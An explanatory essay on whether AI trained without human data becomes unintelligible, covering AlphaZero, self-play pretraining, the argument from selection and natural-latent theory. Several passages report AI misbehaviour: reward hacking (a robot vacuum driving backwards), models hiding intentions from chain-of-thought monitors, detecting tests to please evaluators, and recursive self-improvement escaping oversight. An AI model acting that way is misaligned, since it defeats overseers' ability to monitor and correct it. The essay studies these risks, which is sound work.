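# Whether optimisation without human grounding produces intelligence that people cannot understand

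## What the question asks

An AI system can improve by trial and error, by playing against itself or by training on its own output, with few human examples or judgements to guide it. In *Things Get Strange When AI Starts Training Itself*, an article for The Atlantic, Matteo Wong (2024) called the possible result "unintelligible intelligence", meaning models that are capable in ways people cannot readily understand. Evidence can help settle whether self-training would take a system beyond human understanding. If nobody could follow the result or see its point, whether it counted as intelligence would also depend on what people mean by capability and purpose.

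Wong started from an economic problem. AI companies had used up most of the text on the internet, and the people they paid to rate a model's answers were slow, expensive and inconsistent. Several companies were therefore trying to have one model train another, or train itself. In February 2024 Wong thought superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, was a long way off. Since then the idea has attracted large investments. David Silver led DeepMind's work on self-taught game programs and, in an essay with Richard Sutton, argued for AI that learns from its own experience. He now has a startup, Ineffable Intelligence, that aims to build superintelligence using the methods of those programs. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) put the company's value at $5 billion. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) lists four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, including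 recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors that then do the same.

### Learning from wins and losses

Optimisation means repeatedly changing a system so that it scores higher on some measure. Reinforcement learning is optimisation by trial and error. The system acts and receives a reward, and behaviour that led to a higher reward becomes more likely.

Optimisation without human grounding does not require a computer. *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (Michie, 1963) describes a machine made of matchboxes that learned noughts and crosses. It had 287 boxes, one for each essentially different position the opening player could face. Each box held coloured beads, with a colour for each possible move. To make a move, the operator shook and tilted the box for the current position and played the move shown by the first bead to reach the front. After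 a defeat, Michie removed the chosen bead from every box used in that game. After a draw he added one bead of the same colour to each, and after a win he added three, so moves that had led to good results came up more often. Michie did not build in any explanation of why a corner is a good square or any rule for when to block a line.

Michie also had a computer version, which stored the odds of each move and multiplied them after each game. Suppose a move has a probability of 2/5, which is odds of 2 to 3. If it leads to a win and the multiplier is 2, the odds become 4 to 3 and the probability rises to 4/7. Moves near the end of a game got larger multipliers because they probably affected the result more. The program could play both sides, at about a game a second. When Michie let both sides learn, they reached near-expert play after a few hundred games. This is self-play, in which a system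 learns from games it plays against itself or tasks it sets itself. In trials against an opponent that moved at random, however, the program never became infallible. Michie blamed reinforcements so strong that early accidents became habits.

Chess has far too many positions for matchboxes. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, used a neural network instead, a large array of adjustable numbers called weights, which began at random values. Their program, AlphaZero, learned in a loop:

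1. For each position the network produces a probability for every move, written **p**, and a forecast of the result, *v*.
2. A search plays out 800 simulated continuations, guided by those numbers. The moves it visits most often form a second set of probabilities, **π**, which is usually better than the network's first guess.
3. When the game ends, the rules give the result *z*: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win.
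4. Training adjusts the weights to reduce (*z* − *v*)² − **π**·log **p**, plus a small penalty on large weights. The squared term shrinks as the forecast approaches the actual result. The other term shrinks as the network's first guess approaches the choice of the search.
5. The adjusted network plays the next games.

After four hours of training, AlphaZero had overtaken Stockfish, a champion chess program that relied on features people had written by hand. The full run took nine hours and 44 million games, and the finished program lost none of its 100 match games against Stockfish.

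In both examples a fixed rule determines who has won. An automatic check of this kind is called a verifier. In mathematics the verifier can be a proof checker, a program that tests each step of a formal proof; in programming it can be a test that runs the code. Verifiers are important to self-training because checking an answer is often far easier than finding one. But a verifier tests only specific properties of an answer. For example, a proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but it can't determine whether the theorem was worth proving.

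### Four places where people come in

An ordinary chatbot depends on people in four ways. People wrote its training data, they score its answers or decide what a good answer looks like, and they choose its tasks. It also works in human language. None of the systems in this report removes all four dependencies completely, and the ones that come closest remove different combinations of them.

| System | Training data | Scoring | Working language | Choice of task |
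|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | Human text | Human ratings | Human language | People |
| AlphaZero | Its own games | Rules of the game | Grids of numbers | People |
| Absolute Zero Reasoner | Human text at first, then its own tasks | Running the code | Code and human language | The model, within three types of task |
| Zero-data pretraining | Output of programs it generates | A formula people chose | Bytes | The model, on a machine people chose |

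The Absolute Zero Reasoner, from *Absolute Zero* (2025), is a language model that sets coding problems and solves them. Its designers fixed three types of problem, in which the model must work out a program's output, its input, or a program that connects a given input and output. The model had already learned from human writing before it began setting problems.

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, went further by training two networks from random weights. The generator wrote short programs for a very simple computer that can in principle run any computation, and the learner tried to predict the programs' output bytes. The generator earned more reward when its programs extended what the learner had recently been learning. Neither network trained on human text, yet the learner's predictions of real text, images and music improved during training.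 The models were small, with fewer than 25 million weights. People still shaped the training, because the team picked the reward formula after trying several, chose the simple computer, and tuned the settings by checking how well the learner predicted samples of real text and DNA.

"Without human grounding" is therefore a matter of degree, and even AlphaZero relied on a lot of human input. People invented chess, and Silver and colleagues listed what else they had supplied: inputs shaped like the board, perfect knowledge of the rules, a coding of special moves such as castling, a level of random exploration matched to the usual number of legal moves, and a cap on the length of games. They also trained a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

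Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, disputes DeepMind's claim that programs like AlphaZero start from a blank slate. He treats cognition as a function of built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing the world, built-in knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would have almost nothing but experience. DeepMind's programmers had built in the tree search and, for the Go version, a way of exploiting the symmetry of the board. That version's authors included a four-time European Go champion. Marcus argues that an earlier DeepMind program for Atari video games came closer to a blank slate, because it received only the pixels, the score and the possible joystick moves.

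Part of this argument would apply to any learner. Marcus cites a theorem that no learning algorithm is best for every problem, so each must start with some assumptions, and human infants start with many. The more important issue here is whether the built-in parts carry human ideas about the subject. AlphaZero received the rules of chess but no chess strategy. Its tree search is part of the learner's design, which people could also hand over to AI. In *Continually Self-Improving AI*, a Stanford thesis, Yang (2026) lists three limits that people still place on AI: the finite supply of human data, the difficulty of learning new facts from small collections of text, and the range of algorithms that human researchers can discover.

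### Correction by people and by the world

A system that no longer depends on human opinion may still have environmental grounding, which means that something other than people's opinions corrects it, such as the rules of a game, a proof checker or a physical measurement. Chess has both human and environmental grounding. People invented the rules, but those rules determine whether a position is checkmate, regardless of what anyone thinks.

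Wong's article partly blurs this distinction. He wrote that self-training needs an external check, such as the laws of physics or a list of moral principles. A robot's falls give its controller feedback that doesn't depend on anyone's agreement, but a list of moral principles records what some people believe, and a model has to interpret their words to apply it. Rohan Taori, a Stanford computer scientist, told Wong that in mathematics and games the AI was learning less from another AI than from established criteria.

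No such criterion exists for a pleasant tone or a helpful answer, and Wong reported that human feedback was still crucial for these. When language models did the rating instead, the gains usually stopped after a few rounds. Training on AI-made data also risked "model collapse", in which the model gets progressively worse. Removing human examples while keeping a proof checker is therefore a very different experiment from removing every outside check, and success in the first is weak evidence about the second.

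### Opaque, unlearnable, purposeless

The word "unintelligible" also has more than one meaning. Wong's examples include programs whose inner workings nobody can explain, mathematical proofs that people cannot yet follow, and a robot vacuum cleaner that behaves in a silly way. Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, had earlier combined similar worries in *How the Enlightenment Ends* (The Atlantic, 2018). He imagined machines that gain knowledge "by processes particular to themselves" and apply it to ends outside human understanding.

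A system is opaque if it works by a mechanism that people cannot yet explain. It is unlearnable if it rests on ideas that people could not acquire even with good teaching and plenty of time. It is purposeless to people if it pursues ends they see no point in, whether or not they understand the means. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem*, an essay on AI in science, draws part of this distinction when it separates seeing inside a model from understanding its output.

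AlphaZero was trained in 2017 to win at chess, so its play had a clear purpose even though nobody could read the reasons for a move from its weights. Much of its play was also plainly learnable, since in self-play it arrived at all twelve of the most popular human openings, which players had been learning from one another for generations.

Examples of unlearnability without opacity are harder to find. The best candidate in chess is the endgame tablebase, a table that gives the optimal move in every position with six pieces or fewer, and in some with seven. Its purpose and method are both clear. A computer works backwards from the final positions and records the best move at each step. But if some winning sequences follow no pattern shorter than the table itself, a teacher can offer only a list far too long to memorise. It is hard to establish that no such pattern exists, because calling something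 unlearnable rules out every possible way of teaching it, and a few failed lessons cannot prove that. Wong's proofs that people "can't yet follow" may only need a better explanation.

The vacuum cleaner is the clearest case of behaviour that is purposeless but easy to understand. In Wong's account, a neural network controlling a Roomba was learning not to bump into things. The bumper sensors were all on the front, so it learned to drive backwards. Anyone could understand and copy the trick, but it defeats the reason for avoiding collisions. Cowsik and colleagues saw the same danger in their own design. They first considered rewarding the generator for output that was hard to predict, then noticed that a program could earn that reward by adding random bytes, which would make its output endlessly difficult to predict but provide nothing to learn.

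Better tools for looking inside networks might make them transparent, and better teaching might show that people can learn an idea that seemed alien. Neither would give a purpose to pointless behaviour, such as a vacuum cleaner driving backwards.

### Four views

Some writers expect optimisation without human guidance to make systems harder for people to understand. Others think that capable systems will converge on concepts people can share, because both have to deal with the same world. A third group holds that a system cut off from people will stop improving long before it becomes a superior but incomprehensible mind. A fourth view, from philosophy, is that nobody could recognise an intelligence that nobody could interpret, so it is unclear what calling it intelligent would mean.

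## The view that unguided optimisation leads away from human understanding

Some researchers who want AI to depend less on people expect the change to make it far more capable. Silver and Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that imitating people probably can't produce superhuman ability in many important fields, because good human data is running out and cannot include theorems that nobody has yet proved.

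They propose instead that a system generate its own data by acting and observing the results. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which writes mathematical proofs that a computer can check, started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians. It then generated 100 million more by working with the checker. In 2024 it reached silver-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In a talk that Harris (2025) reported in *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science*, Silver said that giving a machine what people already know leaves open the deepest question in AI, how a machine can learn to solve problems for itself.

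### Human judgement and human language

People who score a chatbot's answers usually do so without seeing what happens when someone acts on them, which Silver and Sutton call prejudgement. Training pushes the system towards actions that raters score highly, so if raters underestimate an unusual action, the system learns to avoid it, however good it really is. Silver and Sutton therefore want rewards that come from an action's consequences, such as a patient's resting heart rate or the measured strength of a new material. People can still supply some of these rewards. For example, someone could eat a cake and report how it tasted, instead of an expert judging the recipe.

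Raters can often recognise a good answer that they could not have produced, so Silver and Sutton overstate the limit when they write that systems trained on human judgement cannot go beyond existing human knowledge. The limit is what raters can recognise, and beyond it Silver and Sutton's reasoning holds. A system trained on the consequences of its actions instead of people's opinions can use strategies that an expert would have marked down, and these are likely to look wrong to people at first.

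Silver and Sutton also think it "highly unlikely" that human language is the best medium for thinking. A language model can in principle carry out any computation by writing intermediate results into its own text and reading them back, but this may be slow or clumsy for most computations. Silver and Sutton expect a system that learns how to think from experience to find more efficient methods, perhaps using symbols of its own or continuous numbers spread across a network. One such method would be latent reasoning, in which a model computes in its internal numbers instead of in words.

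Silver and Sutton add that human language contains human mistakes. An AI trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits in objects, and one trained on the thinking of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond these ways of thinking by testing them against the world, and Silver and Sutton want AI to do the same. This history gives less support to the idea that AI will develop ideas people cannot understand. Each new way of thinking was strange to those who came before, but people could still learn it. Newton's mechanics replaced older ideas because other people could learn it, and universities now teach quantum mechanics to undergraduates.

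Silver and Sutton warn, in one sentence about risks, that AI could become harder to interpret once it relies less on people's data and ways of thinking. They don't predict that people will lose the ability to understand it. They then list some safety benefits of learning from experience. A system could notice that its behaviour was distressing people and change it. Users could also correct a badly chosen reward over time, so that a system told to make paperclips would get a new goal before it used up the Earth's resources.

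People can make these corrections without understanding how the system works, but they need to see what it is doing and know whether they object. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, doubts that this would always be possible. He compares people in this position to a dog being asked whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can indicate whether it would prefer dinner or a walk, but it doesn't know what the choice between two countries involves, and even after the move it will understand little of what happened.

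The last safety benefit Silver and Sutton describe is that a system learning from physical experiments has to wait for the results. A drug trial, for example, takes time however clever its designer is. Harris quotes the particle physicist Kyle Cranmer, who says trial and error works best where experiments are fast and almost free. His colleague Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad gave the example of a program learning to steer protons in the Large Hadron Collider, which could melt the beam pipe with a single mistake. Slow experiments would give people more time to study what a system had learned. Mathematics and programming don't have this delay, because a computer can quickly check millions of attempts.

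### The bitter lesson and the space of possible minds

Sutton had set out the reasoning behind this programme in a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. He found that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that could use increasing computing power had repeatedly beaten methods that relied on human knowledge. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers first tried to build in what experts knew. This helped for a while and satisfied the researchers, but progress then levelled off, and large-scale search or learning overtook their approach as computing became cheaper. Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are too complex for researchers to write down, and that they should build in only methods that let a system discover those contents for itself.

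Sutton's essay was about performance, but its lesson also matters for whether people can understand AI systems. People can understand a hand-written chess rule because a person thought of it before it was put in the program. If programs built from such rules are always outperformed in the end, the most capable systems will be ones whose contents nobody wrote. People would have to work out afterwards what those systems had learned, and Sutton's examples don't show how hard that would be. A learned idea might be one that people already had.

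A second source of the view is the idea that there is a large space of possible minds. In *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* (1984), the philosopher Aaron Sloman proposed that researchers map the many ways a system could be organised and study how the differences affect what it can do, instead of looking for a single line between things with minds and things without. Human minds would occupy one region of this map.

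Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, used a similar picture in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), in which all human minds fit in a tiny circle and machines could occupy the rest of the space. People resemble one another because they belong to one species and inherit the same complex brain machinery. An AI does not share that ancestry, so Yudkowsky warned against assuming that it will think as people do or want the same things.

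The range of possible minds is large enough to include alien ones, but we can't infer from its size how likely a particular training method is to produce one, because training doesn't pick minds at random. Yudkowsky's warning also applies to confident predictions of strangeness, because if possible minds vary so much, "AI will be incomprehensible" is as risky a generalisation as "AI will be like us".

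### The argument from selection

These ideas combine into an argument that is stronger than any of them alone:

1. Training selects a system for its outcomes and ignores how it reaches them.
2. Many different internal organisations produce equally good outcomes.
3. People could follow only a small share of those organisations.
4. Nothing in the training keeps the system within that share.
5. Training will therefore probably produce a system that people cannot follow.

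The claim that many organisations give the same outcome is easy to defend. In noughts and crosses, a short list of rules can produce the same play as a table of the best move in each of Michie's 287 positions. Neural networks offer much more freedom. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, explains that developers give networks far more adjustable weights than the task strictly needs. Training makes many small changes to the weights, each reducing the error slightly, and it can get stuck where no small change helps much. Extra weights give it more ways out and more ways to arrive at the same behaviour.

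However, counting networks exaggerates their variety. Reordering the units in a 100-unit layer, along with their connections, gives about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ networks that compute exactly the same thing, so anyone who understood one would understand them all.

The claim that training depends only on outcomes is roughly true of systems that learn from wins or from a verifier, but developers usually add other pressures. AlphaZero's training, for example, included a small penalty on large weights. Such penalties favour compact solutions, which may or may not be easier to understand. A compressed computer file is also compact, but people can't read it.

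Most of the weight therefore rests on the claims that understandable organisations are rare and that nothing holds a system among them. Let *u* be the share of successful organisations that people could follow. Let *b* be the number of times more likely training is to reach one of these than to reach one of the others. The probability of ending with a system that people can follow is then

*P* = *bu* / (*bu* + 1 − *u*).

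If *u* is one in a million and training does not favour understandable organisations (*b* = 1), *P* is also one in a million. If training favours them by a factor of a million, *P* rises to about a half. The rarity of understandable organisations therefore does not by itself show that training is unlikely to produce one, and nobody knows *u* or *b* for a large network. People who expect machines to converge on human concepts are in effect claiming that *b* is very large.

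The value of *u* also changes over time, because what people can follow depends on their tools and teachers. A better method of looking inside networks would raise *u*. The argument from selection therefore mainly supports the claim that systems will be opaque when they come out of training. It would need a further premise, about what people could never grasp, to show that the systems will be unlearnable.

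Conitzer is less sure than some people that human intelligence is universal, in the sense that a person with enough time could understand anything. He suggests that quantum physics may already be near the limit of what people can grasp intuitively. Physicists can predict the result of a quantum experiment, but they may lack the intuition needed to see what the theory makes possible. He imagines aliens who lack intuition about Newtonian mechanics instead, and who can calculate the result of any Newtonian experiment but never think of the wheel. The comparison makes a limit on human understanding conceivable. It is weaker as evidence that people have reached one, since physicists have used quantum theory to invent lasers and transistors.

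### What human data does and doesn't protect

The argument from selection applies to almost any trained network, including one that learned from human writing. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, works on language models trained on a great deal of human text, yet he writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that AI is "grown more than designed". Training repeats a simple optimisation step an enormous number of times. Researchers can find small mechanisms inside the resulting network, much as neuroscientists do in a brain, but no description that they can fully understand captures how the whole network behaves. He reports that results become harder to interpret as the systems become more capable. A model's capability also becomes harder to judge as it overtakes people on more kinds of task.

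If models that learned from human text are already opaque, then removing the text cannot be the original cause of opacity. But human data can help keep a system's outputs readable. *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* (2026) gives an example of unreadable output, AI-designed computer chips that are too complex for engineers to understand. A chatbot's workings may be just as hard to understand, but its answers are in English.

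OpenAI has relied on this difference. Its reasoning models write out a chain of thought, the intermediate text that comes before an answer, and researchers read it for signs of bad intentions. The company rewards the outcome and tries not to score the chain of thought, because scoring it might teach the model to hide its intentions, which it otherwise has no direct incentive to do. The argument for opacity starts from selection on outcomes alone, but here that selection is a way of keeping the reasoning honest. This can work because the model begins with human language, without which there would be no readable reasoning to preserve, as in a system that began with random weights.

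Pachocki says this protection is weakening. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and to other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. The models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. He thinks OpenAI may be able to counter these trends, for instance by training monitors that read a network's internal activity. His evidence comes from the company's own evaluations, which he summarises in the essay without giving figures.

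### When AI systems build AI systems

Recursive self-improvement might make all this worse. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, warned of this in "A narrowing window to understand AI", a June 2026 editorial in Science. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*, they are concerned that AI systems now design and refine other AI systems in cycles that can outpace human understanding. They call the result operational opacity, meaning that people can see what a system achieves but find it harder and harder to explain how it works.

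Horvitz and West use another term, interactional opacity, for what may happen when many AI agents communicate. The agents' messages could drift from human language and patterns of reasoning. Their behaviour would still make sense within the group, but outsiders would struggle to see how the group reached a decision. A person could in principle understand each agent separately and still be unable to follow what they did together.

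An agent that works with someone for months may build a detailed model of that person's fears and motives. Models may also learn to detect when they are being tested and give the answers that evaluators expect. Horvitz and West add that people could lose interest in understanding AI. An opaque system would then stay opaque even if people were intelligent enough to explain it.

Opacity could compound from one generation of systems to the next. If, for example, people can explain 90 per cent of how the first system works, and nine-tenths as much of each new system as of the one before, they can explain only about 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰) of how the tenth works.

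The argument's weak point is its assumption that people must understand each system to understand the next. People can study the tenth system directly without following how the first nine led to it, as doctors studied the heart long before anyone knew how it had evolved. AI systems could also help people study it, and an AI system could design a successor that is easier to understand than itself. Horvitz and West similarly propose that systems that contribute to their own development should also produce explanations that people can examine, and they regard even partial understanding as useful.

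Compounding is harder to avoid when people have to rely on one system's assessment of the next. Conitzer describes a process in which people must approve each step, do not quite understand it, and let it continue because the AI argues that it is safe. He doubts that a judge deciding on bail would often overrule a program that had labelled the defendant high-risk. It would be harder still to overrule a superhuman AI's endorsement of an even more capable one.

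Conitzer also shows how unsettled the prediction is. In October 2026 he joined a working group on the conditions under which it would make sense to start recursive self-improvement. Its members proposed very different conditions, and he concluded that they had been imagining different outcomes:

- AI that resembles today's but is much better at tasks such as hacking and proving theorems.
- AI that also acts in the physical world, running factories for example, but reasons in terms that people can understand.
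- AI that conceives of the world so differently that people can see it changing and have no idea what is going on.

Only the last of these would be intelligence that people could not understand. Conitzer does not know how anyone would show that the process will stop before reaching it, and he is unsure whether anyone has thought much about the question. He finds hints of it in a 2025 story by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about an AI takeover. The AI in the story comes to think in a language whose content differs from ours, as the language of science differs from folk theory. But people who grow up with folk theories can learn science, so the comparison also suggests that people may be able to learn the AI's language.

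### Opacity as a design choice

Erden accepts that today's networks are incomprehensible but blames the way people build them. A typical network is one large mass of similar units, each responding to hundreds or thousands of others, with no division into parts that do separate jobs. Engineers build almost everything else in levels. Someone can understand a car's brakes without understanding its engine, and can study the brake pads without thinking about the whole car. Erden thinks people could reasonably demand that each level of a system make sense when examined separately, though he doesn't expect a system that has learned from vast amounts of data to be simple.

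Designers could keep a system organised in ways that people can follow, which challenges the claim in the argument from selection that nothing does so. Bryon Aragam, a machine-learning researcher quoted in *Can We Break Open AI's Black Box?*, says that even the biggest and deepest network can have interpretability "baked in from the beginning". One recent attempt is MiCRo, a language model from EPFL with four specialised modules inspired by regions of the brain. GGBA's *EPFL researchers build a brain-inspired AI model that is more transparent* (2026) reports that the modules give users more control over the model.

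Erden knows of no mainstream method that reliably gives a neural network a modular, layered structure. Existing efforts divide the system into parts, but the parts are still ordinary neural networks and just as opaque. Knowing which of four modules handled a question tells a user something about the answer, but not what happened inside the module. Erden hopes that a new approach to AI could draw on evolutionary developmental biology, which studies how changes in an organism's growth shape its evolution. His case shows that opacity has identifiable causes in current designs, but it does not yet include a highly capable system without those causes.

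*The Bitter Lesson* suggests why such a system might be slow to arrive. If structures that suit human minds hold a system back, developers who insist on them will lose to developers who don't. But Sutton's examples concern human knowledge about a subject, such as chess strategy, and requiring a system to have separable parts does not give it any knowledge of chess. Erden also sees practical gains from readable parts. Engineers could repair one component without disturbing the others, or connect what a network has learned to established methods of planning and logic. If he is right, a developer might choose the more understandable design for its performance.

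Developers could also make understanding part of what they optimise by rewarding a system for explaining itself, but a good measure of explanations is hard to find. If people scored explanations by how convincing they were, training would favour persuasive explanations, including false ones. It would be better to test whether someone who had read the explanation could predict what the system would do in a new case, because that prediction could be checked against the system's behaviour.

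## The view that capable systems converge on concepts people can share

The argument from selection leaves open how strongly training favours systems that people can follow. Several writers think training favours them strongly, because a capable system has to deal with the same world as people, and some concepts are useful to anyone in that world. If they are right, a system could start from random weights, never see human text, and still arrive at concepts that people have or could learn.

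### Aliens that count

An early version of this argument was about aliens. Like a system trained from random weights, they would have learned nothing from people. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, argued that people could talk with aliens who wanted to cooperate, because both would think in similar ways. He drew two principles from the fact that every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials.

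Minsky called his first principle economics. He argued that a mind needs symbols for objects, causes and goals to manage scarce resources. The idea of a thing helps it keep track of space and materials, and the idea of a goal helps it decide how to use its time. Minsky considered the objection that aliens might perceive whole scenes at once, without dividing them into objects. He answered that a scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion (2⁵⁰) possible combinations. A mind that stored every scene whole would almost never meet the same one twice, so its experience would be useless. Dividing scenes into objects solves this problem because the same objects appear again in new scenes.

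Minsky's other principle, sparseness, is that when simple processes produce two similar things, those things tend to be identical, so some ideas have no close rivals. He and his student Daniel Bobrow had tested this on Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols by following a finite list of rules. They listed the possible machines and looked at what the first few thousand did. Most got stuck repeating the same steps, and many others erased their input or stopped. The few that did anything interesting all made a string of symbols one longer, again and again, which is a simple form of counting. Minsky thought that any machine that counted differently would need to be so much more complicated that a developing mind would find ordinary counting first.

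Arithmetic is also hard to change slightly. Suppose someone removes the number 4 and defines 2 + 2 as 5. Then 5 has to be even, and so do 7 and 9. After fixing every consequence, they have the old numbers under new names. If they instead make 139 and 145 the same number, then 6 equals zero and 4 + 5 equals 3, and nobody could use the system to keep track of real things. Minsky argues that this is because a few rules have a vast number of consequences, and there are too few short sets of rules to produce every slight variation in those consequences.

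This is a good reason to expect aliens to count. But Minsky only suspected that objects, causes and goals were isolated in the same way, and he called his arguments "very weak". He accepted that sparseness must fail for complicated things, because they can vary in many ways, and that his reasoning might apply only to the early stages of a mind's evolution. The concerns of aliens who had developed far beyond people might be unintelligible to us. A superhuman AI would be more like those aliens than like a mind at an early stage, so Minsky's case gives more support to the claim that it would start from familiar ideas than to the claim that it would keep them.

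Training a neural network adjusts many weights at once rather than trying the simplest programs first. Training on short programs helped Cowsik and colleagues' network to predict real text. This is some evidence that simple programs and the wider world have structure in common, but it doesn't show that the network had formed a concept of number.

### Summaries that the world supplies

In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth (2021) looks for shared concepts in physics. He gives the example of a gear, which contains an enormous number of atoms, though an engineer needs only its angle of rotation to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do. Similarly, in a box of perfectly bouncing balls, chaos amplifies any small uncertainty about the balls' positions and speeds until nobody can predict them, while the total energy, the number of balls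 and the volume of the box stay the same. Anyone who wants to know how the box affects its surroundings therefore has to work with these few quantities.

Wentworth hypothesises that, for most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information about the system that is relevant far away; that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language; and that a wide variety of minds and machines will learn roughly the same ones. To test this, he hoped to build an "abstraction thermometer" that would measure which concepts an environment contains. The hypothesis would pass if the thermometer produced concepts that people recognised when he pointed it at the real world.

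An early simulation supported the first claim. According to a summary in the discussion under Wentworth's post, a follow-up used a randomly connected network of variables and compared distant regions of 110 variables. Three to ten numbers were enough to capture the relationship between two regions. The simulation could not test whether such summaries match human concepts, because people have no concepts for the parts of a random network.

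### Two batches of coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, put the idea into mathematics. A latent is a quantity that an observer does not see directly but uses to explain what it does see. Take two observable parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** for anyone who knows Λ, the two parts are independent, so *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) × *P*(*X*₂ | Λ).
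- **Redundancy:** either part alone is enough to work out Λ.

The temperature of a gas approximately meets both conditions. Measuring any small region gives nearly the same temperature, and once an observer knows the temperature, the motion of the molecules in one region gives almost no further information about their motion in a distant one.

A biased coin illustrates the conditions. Suppose the coin lands heads with probability *p*, and someone flips it in two batches of 1,000. The share of heads in either batch estimates *p* with a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/1000), which is at most about 1.6 percentage points. This is approximate redundancy, because both batches give nearly the same estimate of *p*.

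To illustrate mediation, suppose that *p* is 0.7. An observer who doesn't know this and sees 700 heads in the first batch will expect about 700 in the second. For an observer who already knows *p*, the best forecast for the second batch is 700 even if the first contained 730 heads, because the first batch adds no information about the second.

The exact order of heads and tails in the first batch fails the redundancy condition because it can't be recovered from the second batch. The bias meets the condition only approximately, since no finite number of flips determines it exactly. Rounding the bias to the nearest ten percentage points would make it easier to recover from either batch, but the rounded figure would no longer explain everything the batches have in common, because both would still carry information about where the true bias lay within that range.

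### What the theorem guarantees

Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may use different concepts to do so. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure Bob's concept determines hers, whatever concept he uses to explain the connection between the parts, if and only if her concept is natural.

In the proof, Bob's concept must carry all the information that the two parts share, or it would leave some of their connection unexplained. Alice can work out a natural concept from either part, so it consists of shared information, and Bob's concept must contain it. This redundancy condition, that each part determines Alice's concept, is also necessary. Bob could use the complete record of the first batch of flips as his concept, which is clumsy but explains the connection, or he could equally use the record of the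 second. His concept contains Alice's in both cases only if each batch determines hers.

The theorem also works when its conditions hold only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell calculate an example using whether most tosses in a batch are heads or tails. They measure uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in tossing a fair coin. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, someone who has seen one batch has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. The theorem then implies that someone who knows only the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair.

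The result depends on strong assumptions. The agents must make the same predictions and agree on how to divide what they observe into parts. Bob's concept must fully explain the connection between those parts, and a natural concept must exist.

The guarantee is also lopsided. If people use a natural concept, an AI that meets the assumptions has the information needed to reconstruct it. But the AI may also have a great deal of information that people lack, as Bob does when he remembers every flip, and the theorem does not guarantee that people can access it. Even the reconstruction could be hard in practice. If Bob encrypted the bias with a strong cipher, his records would determine it, but Alice might never manage to read them. Wentworth and Lorell accept that two agents would still have to do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which natural concepts.

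*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) showed that two agents can nearly agree in their predictions without sharing concepts. Suppose that a channel carries a million-bit message. Alice is nearly certain that the output copies the input, and Bob is nearly certain that the two are unrelated, but each gives the other's view a probability of about one in a quadrillion. By a standard measure, their predictions differ by only about 50 bits, which is about as much evidence as it would take to change either one's mind. Alice's natural concept is the whole message, while Bob sees no relationship to explain and so needs no concept. Comparing one message with its output would show which of them is right. Some readers replied that these two agents believe in very different worlds, and that an AI and a person who had studied the same environment might never disagree in this way.

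Noise causes a more common problem. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) points out that a typical pair of variables has no exact natural latent. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) describes Alice and Bob watching a room through cameras in opposite corners. They ought to share the concept of what is in the room, but one per cent of noise is enough to rule out an exact natural latent. The theory therefore depends on how large the errors are in real cases. Wentworth and Lorell had hoped to show that wherever there is a looser natural latent, one that allows for randomness, there is also a strict one, but they reported in their post introducing *Natural Latents* that the proof had a fatal flaw.

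A later theory, Sam Eisenstat's condensation, deals with sets of related concepts instead of a single summary. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* illustrates it with 36 points in four clusters, arranged in two groups. An observer could describe the points one by one, or describe the groups, the clusters within them and each point's position within its cluster. Eisenstat scores a description by how little information someone needs to account for any chosen subset of the points, and the layered description scores much better overall. If two agents find descriptions with perfect scores, each concept, together with the broader ones above it, determines its counterpart in the other agent's description. The theorem about natural latents is a special case. A perfect score is possible only when a single observation reveals every concept that applies to it, so here too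 the exact result covers only very clean data.

### Different interests and different senses

Two minds in the same world may pay attention to different things. In the discussion under his post, Wentworth accepted that a tribe on a tropical island might have no concept of snow, and that aliens who watched Earth but cared about nothing on its surface would probably have no concept of a tree. He thinks a mind's values determine which concepts it uses from a fixed set with gaps between them. A mind can use the concept of a tree or do without it, but there is no slightly different tree concept for it to use instead. This would help explain how children learn a word from a handful of examples, which would be too few to identify one meaning in a continuous range.

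Differences of this kind are usually easy to overcome. An islander can learn what snow is on a first trip to a cold country, and people whose ancestors had no number zero now learn it at school.

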